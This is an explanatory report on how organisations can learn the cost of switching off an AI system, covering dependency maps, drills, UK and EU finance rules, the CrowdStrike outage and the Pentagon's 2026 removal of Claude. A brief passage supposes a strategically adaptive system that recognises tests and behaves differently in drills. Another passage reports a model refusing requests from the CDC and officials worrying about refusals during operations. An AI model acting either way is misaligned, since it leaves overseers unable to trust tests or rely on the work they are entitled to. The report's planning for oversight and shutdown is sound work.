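# Shutdown drills, dependency mapping and tabletop exercises for AI deployments

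## Why the cost of stopping an AI system should be known in advance

Shutdown drills, dependency maps and tabletop exercises help an organisation find out, before an emergency, what would happen if it had to switch off an AI system it relies on. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in the guidance to its AI Risk Management Framework that a system may need to be switched off because it has reached the end of its life, or because monitoring has found a danger nobody can fix in time. Customers can also lose a model without choosing to, as happened when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026.

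Two questions need separate answers. Will the system stop when someone tells it to? And what else happens when it does?

A company can usually stop a model that runs on servers it controls. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall in the article *What even is an AI kill switch?* According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system inside a data centre is fairly straightforward, but it is doubtful that anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. Even so, when ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of them, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

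Stopping an AI system can also affect the work around it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of, and point out that an organisation can have both the legal authority and the physical means to switch something off but no workable way to carry on afterwards. Vermeer similarly argues that even where a switch is trivial to build, the harm to operations and competitiveness discourages people from using it. Whether anyone orders a shutdown therefore depends partly on its consequences.

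### An insurer switches off its claims system

Insurance claims are a good example because the work is routine and many people are waiting for the result. In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how seven AI agents (programs that each carry out one part of the task) check the customer's cover, match the claim to a weather event, look for fraud and work out a payment. A human then decides whether to pay. Allianz says a claim that could take four days or more now takes a day or a few hours.

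If Allianz had to switch Nemo off the morning after a storm, the direct effects would fall on the people who use its output. Reviewers would receive raw forms instead of finished summaries, and would have to do the checks by hand or leave claims waiting. Customers who had lost the food in their fridges would go back to waiting for days. With claims of about 250 dollars each, this would not be a disaster.

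Switching off the system also indirectly affects people who never dealt with it. After a storm, the same staff handle claims for damaged houses, which is why, according to Allianz, the small claims used to take so long. If managers move staff onto the food claims, a homeowner with a hole in the roof waits longer. The harm therefore depends heavily on the date, and the same switch-off in a quiet week might do almost none.

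Effects can also spread through a shared supplier. The US insurer Travelers answers calls about car damage with an assistant that uses OpenAI's models, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). If an insurer loses its supplier's model, everything else it has built on that model fails at once, which may include the fallback meant to do the work while the system is off. A firm that sends some claims to people every day is better placed to cope. According to the consultancy McKinsey, the British insurer Aviva uses more than 80 AI models in its claims work but sends personal-injury cases to a human by default.

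A well-documented case involving ordinary software illustrates how large such effects can be. Change Healthcare carries claims and payments between US pharmacies, doctors, hospitals and insurers. On 21 February 2024 criminals encrypted its systems with ransomware, and its owner, UnitedHealth Group, cut the connections to its data centres to keep the infection from spreading. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), the group's chief executive called the shutdown "extremely disruptive" but defended it as right. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand. In mid-March the American Hospital Association surveyed about 1,000 hospitals, of which 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care. Most called their workarounds very labour-intensive (AHA, 2024).

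By 26 April UnitedHealth had advanced more than 6.5 billion dollars to healthcare providers. Witty conceded that some early estimates of what providers needed had been too low, because the company could not see enough of their claims. The company learned how much providers depended on its system only during the outage. The figures overstate the effect of the disconnection alone, since the ransomware had already locked the systems, and nobody can now separate the two effects.

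Some effects outlast the stop. In the same hospital survey, AHA found that 60% needed between two weeks and three months to return to normal once Change Healthcare was fully working again. (The outage was still going on when the hospitals answered, so this was a forecast.)

A claims model's past decisions also remain in force after it is stopped. If Allianz stopped Nemo because the fraud check was faulty, customers whom reviewers had refused on its advice would stay refused until somebody reopened their files. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) looked at algorithms that their owners had abandoned and found that, in most cases where the algorithm had been in use, the owners did not review its harmful decisions. British exam boards were an exception, because they withdrew the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that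 staff can also go on using a withdrawn system's categories and thresholds as informal good practice, although it says that for one of its cases, a tool at Amazon, this is an inference that no documents confirm.

### Five ways to find out

A *dependency map* lists the services, processes and people that work worse, or not at all, when the AI system stops. For each one, it also lists the substitutes and how long it can go without the system. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) sorts dependencies by what could replace the AI. A firm can swap a "substitutable" one for another model or supplier, and can run a "degradable" one by hand or with simple rules. An "irreducible" one has no fallback. Nemo looks degradable, as long as Allianz keeps enough people who can check a claim unaided. The mapmaker can observe contracts, network connections and what staff say about their work, but has to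 assume that the list is complete and that the substitutes work. Shelby doubts that the list is usually complete, because AI often arrives inside a bought product or through a team that never registered it. Shelby also calls a fallback "fictional" if it relies on a manual process that the firm has dismantled but that is still listed in the register. In *Statement 40*, the Digital Transformation Agency asks Australian government agencies to do a similar analysis before they retire an AI system.

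*Failure injection*, also called chaos engineering, means deliberately breaking or withholding a component to see how the rest behaves. An engineer might block Nemo's weather check for one claim in a hundred, for ten minutes, and watch whether those claims reach a human or sit unseen in a queue. Engineers keep the blast radius, meaning the users and services that the test can affect, small. The test lets them observe real software under a real fault. But staff who easily absorb one claim in a hundred may be unable to handle all of them, so the engineer has to assume that the small failure predicts the large one. The next real fault may also differ from the one the engineer chose.

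A *playbook* is the written plan for an incident: who decides, who acts, in what order, and how someone checks the result. Writing one may reveal that colleagues disagree about who is in charge, but it doesn't test whether the people named can be reached or whether the steps work. ISACA wants the plan to cover ownership, escalation, decision authority and fallback options, and NIST adds thresholds for stopping the system and criteria for switching it back on. NIST also warns that indiscriminate termination or deletion may increase an organisation's risk, for instance when investigators later need the system. Only 12% of the people ISACA polled said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% did not know whether a documented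 process existed.

In a *tabletop exercise*, the people responsible talk through a scripted scenario without touching live systems. The organisers interrupt with injects, new pieces of information that force a decision. For example, ten minutes after the claims team agrees to switch Nemo off, a note might arrive that a cyclone will reach Queensland that night. Observers can see who believes they have the authority to stop the system and how long the argument takes. But the exercise relies on participants' beliefs about what the systems and staff can do. If the head of claims promises that thirty people can take over within two hours, the exercise proceeds on that assumption.

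A *shutdown drill* tests that promise. The organisation withdraws the AI system, or part of it, for a limited time, and the thirty people have to do the work. Managers can count the claims that pile up, note which other departments ring to complain, and time the restart. The drawback is that some customers have to wait. Managers can treat the result as the cost of a real stop only if they assume that a short, announced interruption resembles a long, sudden one. An afternoon's drill will also miss any effect that takes a month to build up.

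A *strategically adaptive system* can model how people test it and change its behaviour accordingly. Good behaviour in a drill is weaker evidence of how such a system would behave in a real shutdown than it would be for a program that only sorts forms into piles.

### What the knowledge is worth

Drills cost money and annoy customers, so it is fair to ask what operators gain from them. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing $400 million in harm. Keeping it running then costs $20 million on average (0.05 × $400 million). Stopping it costs either $5 million or $50 million, depending on how much else relies on it. The operator considers the two equally likely, so the average cost of stopping is $27.5 million. An operator who knows only this keeps the system running, since $20 million is less than $27.5 million.

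Now suppose that a drill reveals the true cost of stopping before the operator has to choose.

| True cost of stopping | Without a drill | After a drill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Keeps running, expected loss 20 million | Stops, loses 5 million |
| 50 million | Keeps running, expected loss 20 million | Keeps running, expected loss 20 million |
| Average | 20 million | 12.5 million |

The drill reduces the expected loss from 20 million to 12.5 million, so it is worth 7.5 million. Decision theorists call this the value of information. All of it comes from the top row, where stopping is cheap but an uninformed operator would leave a dangerous system on for fear that stopping would be expensive.

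The drill has value only because it can change the decision. If the two possible costs were 25 and 50 million, the operator would keep the system running either way, and the drill would be worth nothing. If the chance of harm were 10%, running the system would have an expected cost of 40 million, and an operator who had not run the drill would stop it. The drill would then be worth 5 million, because it would show the operator when stopping costs more than running.

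An operator who learns that stopping the system would cost 50 million can also build a better fallback. If the fallback would cut that cost to 5 million and there is time to build it, building it for less than 15 million and then stopping the system is cheaper than leaving it on, which has an expected cost of 20 million.

The figure of 7.5 million depends on some generous assumptions. It excludes the cost of the drill, so it is the most the operator should pay for one, including any disruption. It also requires that stopping remove all the danger, which would be false if other copies kept running or if people had already acted on bad outputs. The operator is assumed to know the 5% chance of harm and the 400 million loss, and that chance is assumed to be the same whether stopping is cheap or expensive. Finally, the operator is assumed to make a single choice and care only about the average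 outcome. A firm that a 400 million loss would bankrupt should be more willing to stop than an operator that considers only averages.

Above all, the drill has to be accurate. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability *q*, whichever cost is the true one. Half the time it indicates that stopping is cheap, so the operator stops, at an expected cost of 5*q* + 50(1 − *q*) million. The other half of the time the operator keeps running the system, at an expected cost of 20 million. The overall expected loss is 35 − 22.5*q* million. A drill that is right nine times in ten is still worth 5.25 million, but one that is right two times in three is worth nothing. Below that accuracy, an operator who trusts the drill does worse than one who never held it. If the drill is no better than a coin toss, the expected loss is 23.75 million instead of 20 million.

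Real drills are also likely to underestimate the cost of stopping more often than they overestimate it, because managers may hold them in quiet weeks, with extra staff on hand and everyone warned in advance.

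## How finance rules require firms to map and test their dependencies

Banks and insurers in the UK and the EU must by law find out what would happen if a system they rely on stopped working. Lawmakers had cyberattacks and computer failures in mind, but the rules cover AI models just as they cover payment systems. These rules are the most developed legal example of how to prepare for an AI shutdown.

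The UK rules took effect on 31 March 2022. The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, gave firms until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could keep their most important services within limits they set themselves. The European Union's counterpart, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), also specifies what firms' contracts with technology suppliers must contain.

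### From a list of services to a severe test

A firm begins with the services its customers receive. Under the UK rules, an important business service is one that the firm provides to identifiable outside users and whose disruption could threaten the firm's soundness, the stability of UK finance or, for an insurer, the protection of policyholders. Paying insurance claims could qualify. An AI model that reads claim forms would go on the map as something that claims payment needs, but it would not be an important business service itself because no customer receives it. The PRA gives the example of a trade that cannot go ahead until the risk department clears it. The important service is executing the trade, and the clearance has to be resilient because the trade depends on it.

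Next, the firm records the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each service, including anything outside suppliers provide. European Union law also requires a more technical record of how the firm has configured its systems, how those systems depend on one another, and which processes rely on an outside technology supplier.

The firm then sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it can accept. In the UK, this always includes a length of time and can also include a volume, such as a number of interrupted transactions. One way to find the limit is to imagine the service gone for a day, then two days, and so on until the harm becomes serious. If a bank concludes that five days without a service would endanger the financial system, it has to set its tolerance within five days. The PRA tells firms to ignore the likelihood and cause of the disruption, and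 to choose a limit that holds even at the busiest times.

The limit also depends on whose losses count. The PRA gives the example of a firm that holds shares and bonds for asset managers. Six hours of disruption would harm the firm's customers, who could no longer settle their trades, and eight hours would damage its reputation badly enough to threaten the firm itself. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks after consumers and markets, is concerned with the harm to customers, while the PRA is concerned with the threat to the firm. The firm can satisfy both regulators by preparing for the six-hour limit. An organisation outside finance has no regulator to settle this and would have to decide for itself whose harm sets the limit.

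The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot vouch for the data, and it does not want firms to restart too early just to meet a tolerance. It also treats a service that runs on unreliable information as outside its tolerance. If a claims model answers promptly but wrongly, the service is therefore already in breach, and a manager cannot justify leaving the model on by pointing out that claims are still being processed.

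Finally, the firm tests whether it can stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. It can make a scenario harder by removing more resources or making them unavailable for longer. The PRA also wants firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance, so the board can judge whether that failure is acceptable and explain its reasoning to supervisors.

The tests may be paper assessments, simulations or trials on live systems, and a live trial should not create a material risk of disruption. That caution is reasonable, but it pushes firms towards paper tests, in which the fallback is assumed to work. European Union rules are somewhat stricter. Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and again after any substantive change to the systems behind critical functions. All but the smallest firms must include scenarios in which they switch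 from their main systems to the backups.

### Drawing the map as a graph

The UK rules let firms choose the form of the map. A graph works well. Each service, team, program and supplier is a node, with an arrow from it to every node that depends on it. An AI system's direct dependants are one arrow away, and following further arrows leads to the indirect ones.

Arrows alone would exaggerate the damage, because some nodes have substitutes and others can manage for a while. The map therefore needs two more pieces of information. For each thing that a node needs, it lists the options that would do, and it gives the time *b* that the node can carry on once all of them have gone. The time *T* at which a node stops is then

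*T*(node) = the smallest, over all its needs, of [ *b* + the largest *T* among the options for that need ]

The system that someone switches off has *T* = 0, and anything that keeps working has an infinite *T*. A need goes unmet when every option for meeting it has failed, and a node stops once any need has been unmet for longer than the node can tolerate.

Suppose an insurer uses a claims assistant built on a model called M, and M stops working. The insurer's backup assistant, bought from a different company, also runs on M, although the insurer assumes it is independent. The payments team always has two days' worth of approved claims in hand, and the builders who repair customers' houses can work for five days before they need the money.

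| Node | What it really needs | Can carry on for | Stops, according to the insurer's map | Really stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant | Model M | 0 days | At once | At once |
| Backup assistant | Model M | 0 days | Never | At once |
| Claims assessment | Either assistant | 0 days | Never | At once |
| Claims payment | Claims assessment | 2 days | Never | After 2 days |
| House repairs | Claims payment | 5 days | Never | After 7 days |

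The insurer's map is missing only one arrow, from M to the backup assistant. Payments would stop in two days and repairs in a week, but the missing arrow leads the insurer to believe that customers would notice nothing.

The same calculation can find shared suppliers. The mapmaker removes each supplier in turn, recalculates the times, and counts how many services stop. It is worth doing the same for staff. If the claims and complaints departments both name the same thirty staff as their fallback, either plan can work, but not both on the same day. The PRA asks firms to consider, when they set tolerances, what happens if related services that share resources fail together.

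### A five-day stop and the backlog it leaves

The graph shows each node as either working or stopped, but a fallback often does only part of the job. The firm then has to calculate how fast unfinished work piles up.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and uses an AI system to process them. Without the system, staff can process only 3,000 a day, so the backlog grows by 7,000 a day and reaches 35,000 after a five-day shutdown. After the restart, the insurer can process 12,000 claims a day, but 10,000 new ones still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 2,000 a day. Clearing it takes another 17.5 days, and the insurer is back to normal 22.5 days after the shutdown began.

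More generally, let *D* be the length of the stop in days, *a* the number of claims arriving each day, *f* the number that the fallback can handle and *c* the capacity after the restart. Then

recovery time = *D* × (*a* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *a*)

Each day of shutdown adds three and a half days of recovery here. Recovery time depends heavily on spare capacity. If the insurer could process only 10,500 claims a day after the restart, recovery would take 70 days, and at 10,000 a day the backlog would never clear. If the staff kept processing their 3,000 claims a day on top of the 12,000, recovery would take a week.

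With an impact tolerance, the insurer can use these numbers to work out how many staff it needs. If it sets its limit at 20,000 waiting claims, it reaches that limit after 20,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 2.9 days. To last five days, it would need enough trained people to handle 6,000 claims a day, twice its current capacity.

If staff handle claims in order of arrival, the longest any customer waits is three and a half days, after claiming a day and a half into the stop. That is far less than the 22.5 days it takes to return to normal. If staff handle urgent claims first, and fewer than 3,000 urgent claims arrive each day, those claims need hardly wait at all, although some of the others will wait longer. The number of waiting claims is the same in both cases, so a tolerance based only on that number is not enough, and the insurer should also limit how long an urgent claim may wait.

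If a storm raises arrivals to 15,000 claims a day during the stop, the backlog reaches 60,000, and clearing it takes 30 days even if arrivals return to normal as soon as the system restarts.

Even these figures are optimistic. They hold only if staff can process 3,000 claims a day for five days, which they may not manage if they are out of practice, and if nobody submits the same claim twice out of impatience. The system's earlier decisions must also have been sound. If the insurer stopped the system because it was making mistakes, and had to recheck the previous ten days of decisions, the backlog would grow by 100,000 claims. With room for only 2,000 extra claims a day, rechecking them would take another 50 days.

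### Registers, exit plans and critical suppliers

The insurer in the table above made a mistake about a supplier. European Union law requires every financial firm to keep a register of its technology service contracts and to mark those that support critical or important functions. Before signing a contract that supports such a function, the firm must check whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other things. If the supplier may subcontract the work, the firm must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the work.

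The firm also needs an exit plan that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must find alternatives in advance, plan the move and test the plan. Contracts for critical functions must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves elsewhere. A transition period suits a bank that has chosen to change suppliers, but it would do little for one whose supplier has to withdraw a model at once because of a government order or a newly found danger. DORA addresses sudden loss elsewhere, by requiring the authorities who write the detailed standards for continuity tests to cover suppliers' insolvency and, where relevant, political risks in suppliers' home countries.

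DORA also requires firms to design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly to stop a problem from spreading. A firm that has also mapped its dependencies should have a better idea of what cutting a connection will disrupt than UnitedHealth had when it disconnected Change Healthcare.

Supervisors can combine firms' registers to see when hundreds of banks rely on the same company, which no bank can tell from its own register alone. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets first collected data from firms' registers, then published a list of 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, data-centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists, according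 to *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* by the law firm TLT.

The authorities apply four criteria, which European Union law sets out:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given how many firms use it and how large they are
- how important those firms are to the rest of the financial system
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
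- how hard it would be to replace, considering both the lack of alternatives and the difficulty of moving data and work elsewhere

The third criterion corresponds to the indirect links in the graph. A supplier can qualify because other suppliers depend on it, even if few banks have a contract with it.

Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that designation brings a supplier under direct EU oversight. One of the three authorities leads that oversight. Without designation, a supervisor would have to work mainly through the banks, each of which is only one of the supplier's many customers. Firms still have to prepare for a designated supplier's failure, because designation does not provide a fallback. No single exit plan can prevent a rush to the same replacement. If a hundred banks have all chosen the same second supplier, they may all turn to it at once, and it may not have the capacity to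 serve them.

The UK has a similar scheme. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists nine suppliers that the Treasury had designated by 17 November 2026. The first four were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The other five were BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide services such as investment software and payments technology. None of the nine mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft sell access to models, but oversight applies only to specific services that matter to the whole financial system, so designating a company does not automatically bring its models under supervision.

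### How much finance relies on a few AI suppliers

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in a series the Bank runs with the FCA. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. These systems made up about 7% of all the AI systems that firms reported, but their number had grown since 2024.

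Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their own systems, but only 24% claimed it for suppliers' systems. For those, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and on contracts. The missing arrow in the insurer's map could easily go unnoticed at such a firm, because somebody at the supplier would have to volunteer the information. Firms seem to expect the problem to grow. Critical dependence on suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

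The computing power behind these systems comes from very few companies. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article about the survey. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) gives comparable figures from the previous survey, when the top three had 73% of cloud providers and 44% of model providers. A bank could choose models from two developers, and both could still run in the same company's data centres. The exact percentages should be treated with caution because, as 凤凰网 notes, only about 100 firms completed the questionnaire, and they reported on themselves. The percentages also count relationships rather than the amount of work each supplier does. A bank may use one supplier for a minor experiment and another for every payment it makes.

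The European Central Bank also found that shared AI suppliers can expose financial firms to the same risks even when the firms use AI for different tasks, in research published on 18 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, one bank may use a model to score loan applications and another may use it to look for fraud. Both would be in trouble if the model disappeared, even though neither bank depends on the other. The researchers called for better data on how firms use AI and stronger oversight of critical suppliers. In 2026, the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that a group of public and private experts it had set up with the FCA was working on the risk of depending on a few model providers.

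### What happened when CrowdStrike's update failed

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike put these rules to a public test on 19 July 2024. The update was to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers, and it crashed Windows machines. No large financial AI supplier has yet provided a public test of the rules. The UK's deadline for firms to stay within their tolerances was still eight months away when the machines crashed, so some firms were further along in their preparations than others.

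*CrowdStrike outage*, published by the FCA, describes how firms coped with the incident. Firms that had mapped their important services and what those services needed could decide what to restore first. Those that had also mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, quickly understood how exposed they were and could act to limit the effects. Firms also benefited from having rehearsed severe scenarios, including ones that hit several important services at once, and from having tested their plans for keeping customers informed.

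The FCA also found that some of the firms in trouble were themselves suppliers to other regulated firms, so the disruption spread from one to the next. DORA's list of critical suppliers excludes financial firms that provide technology services to other financial firms, which already have their own supervisors, so a bank can't assume the list covers everything it depends on.

This evidence that mapping works is encouraging but not strong. The FCA does not say how many firms had mapped well or badly, or measure how much sooner the better-prepared ones recovered. It was also assessing the benefits of its own rules. Firms with good maps may also have better engineers and more money, which could explain part of the difference. The FCA found minimal harm to consumers, so the outage did not push most firms near their limits.

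A map would help a firm decide which machines to repair first when many fail at once and engineers cannot fix them all immediately. A firm that has already ranked its services can make that decision in minutes. If an AI model were withdrawn, there might be nothing to repair. The firm would instead have to ration its trained staff, and would need to know which services could wait for them.

### Whether the maps can keep up

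A dependency map can quickly go out of date, and firms often cannot trace dependencies beyond their immediate suppliers. Both problems are worse for AI because a software company can replace the model inside its product between yearly reviews without its customers noticing.

The rules partly address changes in dependencies. The PRA expects firms to update their maps at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. European Union law requires firms to update their inventories periodically and after every major change, and requires suppliers of critical functions to report developments that might materially affect their ability to deliver the agreed service. But if the company behind the backup assistant moves it to model M and it works as well as before, the company may see nothing to report, even though the insurer has lost its independent fallback. An insurer that wants to know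 about such changes should have the contract require notice of any change of model.

Registers help with suppliers' suppliers mostly at the industry level, where supervisors can use them to spot a company that many firms depend on indirectly. An individual insurer still has to ask which model its backup runs on, because its contract with the backup's seller does not have to name the model. The PRA allows firms to ask suppliers for their own dependency maps but does not always require it.

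Repeated testing can reveal dependencies that the paperwork leaves out, provided that the test disables the right component. Suppose the insurer tests its fallback by blocking its own connection to model M. The claims assistant will fail and the backup will take over, because the backup reaches M through another company's account. The insurer will wrongly conclude that it can withstand an outage of M. To find the hidden link, it has to ask the backup's supplier to cut off M as well. Engineers can do this on a small scale with failure injection, and contracts can make it possible. The PRA expects both parties to a major outsourcing contract to test their contingency plans and, where appropriate, to support each other's tests.

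The objection is right that the maps are incomplete, but they are still useful. Firms with imperfect maps responded faster to CrowdStrike's mistake. A map's errors are also more likely to make a service look too resilient than too fragile. Adding a forgotten dependency to the graph can make a service stop sooner or leave the time unchanged, but can never delay it. Adding a forgotten substitute would have the opposite effect, but a firm is less likely to overlook a backup it pays for than a link buried in somebody else's product. When a map indicates that a service would survive the loss of an AI model, the firm should therefore treat that as the map's least certain entry and test it first.

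## Removing Claude from the Pentagon, March to October 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the US military could use on its classified networks. On 27 February the government gave the Defense Department six months to remove it. The department's leaders already knew that they relied on Claude, but it was only after the order that they asked offices and contractors across the department to find out where they used it.

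Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The dispute was over Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions.

### An order with a moving deadline

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the clearest record of the first days and quotes the official posts in full. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that agencies like the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain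 risk. The label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on national security systems, and it bars them from contracts for those systems. Hegseth's formal letter is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. The Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March (Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Six months from Hegseth's post would have been 27 August. But CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a memo of 6 March in which Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's technology, which moved the deadline to 2 September. (The court dates this memo to 5 March.) On 26 March a judge temporarily blocked the designation but left the department free to change suppliers. A week later Davies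 issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) gives the new deadline as 29 September.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) clarifies that he was referring to classified systems. On that schedule, the removal took seven months from Trump's post.

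Throughout that time, nobody could be sure the ban would last. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, considering a designation under a different law, ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

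### What the leaders already knew

The Pentagon had begun to recognize its dependence on Claude before the ban. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that Michael became alarmed in January, after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Anthropic had asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played a part in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next operation, and took the problem to Hegseth.

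The court later found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. But a model can still refuse requests without anyone intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

By mid-February, a senior official had conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). On 25 February, two days before the order, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic* (2026).

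Pentagon leaders could have put Claude on a dependency map and noted that it had no substitute on classified networks, but what depended on it was much less clear. Civilian agencies were no better prepared. The Department of Health and Human Services had already announced that it would disable Claude when, on 2 March, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

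### Why swapping the model is the quick part

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing a model on a classified network can take minutes. The software around Claude sends it text and receives text back, and an engineer can point that software at another model. The department had some practice with this, because Claude models can't be updated like ordinary software and each new version completely replaces the last. But a new version of Claude probably behaves more like the old one than a rival's model would.

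The harder work is replacing what people have built around the model. Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting, gathers data from many sources and helps analysts find places of military interest. Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts (written instructions for a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks). A source told Reuters that Palantir would therefore have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of Maven (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Reuters could not establish how long that would take.

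Suppose a workflow uses a model to list every place name in an intelligence report with its coordinates, for another program to map. Claude may always write the coordinates in the format the program requires, because a developer adjusted the prompt until it did. A new model might format them differently given the same prompt. Somebody will fix the problem if the program crashes, but if the program accepts the coordinates and puts a marker in the wrong place, the error may go unnoticed. Engineers therefore need to run the new model on old reports whose correct answers they know.

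Small differences also add up over a long workflow. If a new model handles each step correctly 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, a five-step workflow succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The engineers may have to adjust every prompt, even though the new model is nearly as reliable as the old one at each step.

Maven was also in use during the war with Iran. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If the military had fallen back on people, it would have had to examine far fewer targets or examine them less carefully. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that even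 starting to move these operations off Claude would take more than a month.

### Clearance for classified networks

A working replacement still needs several approvals before it can run. The supplier needs a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting. The cloud service that hosts the model needs authorisation to hold sensitive data. The department and its cloud providers test each new model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with a baseline and with what people would say. The military may also have to recertify the larger system that contains the model.

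These approvals take time because each one covers a particular configuration. A reviewer who approved Maven with Claude has learned little about how it would handle secrets, or how it might fail, with a different model. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Just before the order, the sources for Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected a wait of three months or longer for a comparably powerful tool on classified networks. MeriTalk reported that Michael expected minimal disruption.

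| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Three months or longer to regain a comparable tool (Defense One's sources) | Replacements still in testing in early June, after more than three months |
| Six months to phase out Claude (Trump and Hegseth) | About 90% of classified work moved after six and a half months, the rest due after seven |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an old one (Saunders) | Maven moved "months" before September |
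| Minimal disruption (Michael) | Some staff went back to Excel, and developers stood to lose the agents they had built |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael is the source for both the 90% figure and the date of Maven's move, and he had a strong incentive to present the transition as a success.

Even so, the longest forecast seems to have been too pessimistic, probably for several reasons. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had models on the military's unclassified networks, and talks about classified access had begun before the order. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. Palantir also kept Maven and changed the model inside it, whereas Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system. An order from the president probably sped up the paperwork too, and a hospital or bank replacing a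 model could not count on that kind of help.

The seven months also reflect a planned replacement, with Claude still running. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the transition, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. If Claude had disappeared on 27 February, the military would have had to manage without it during the same rebuilding.

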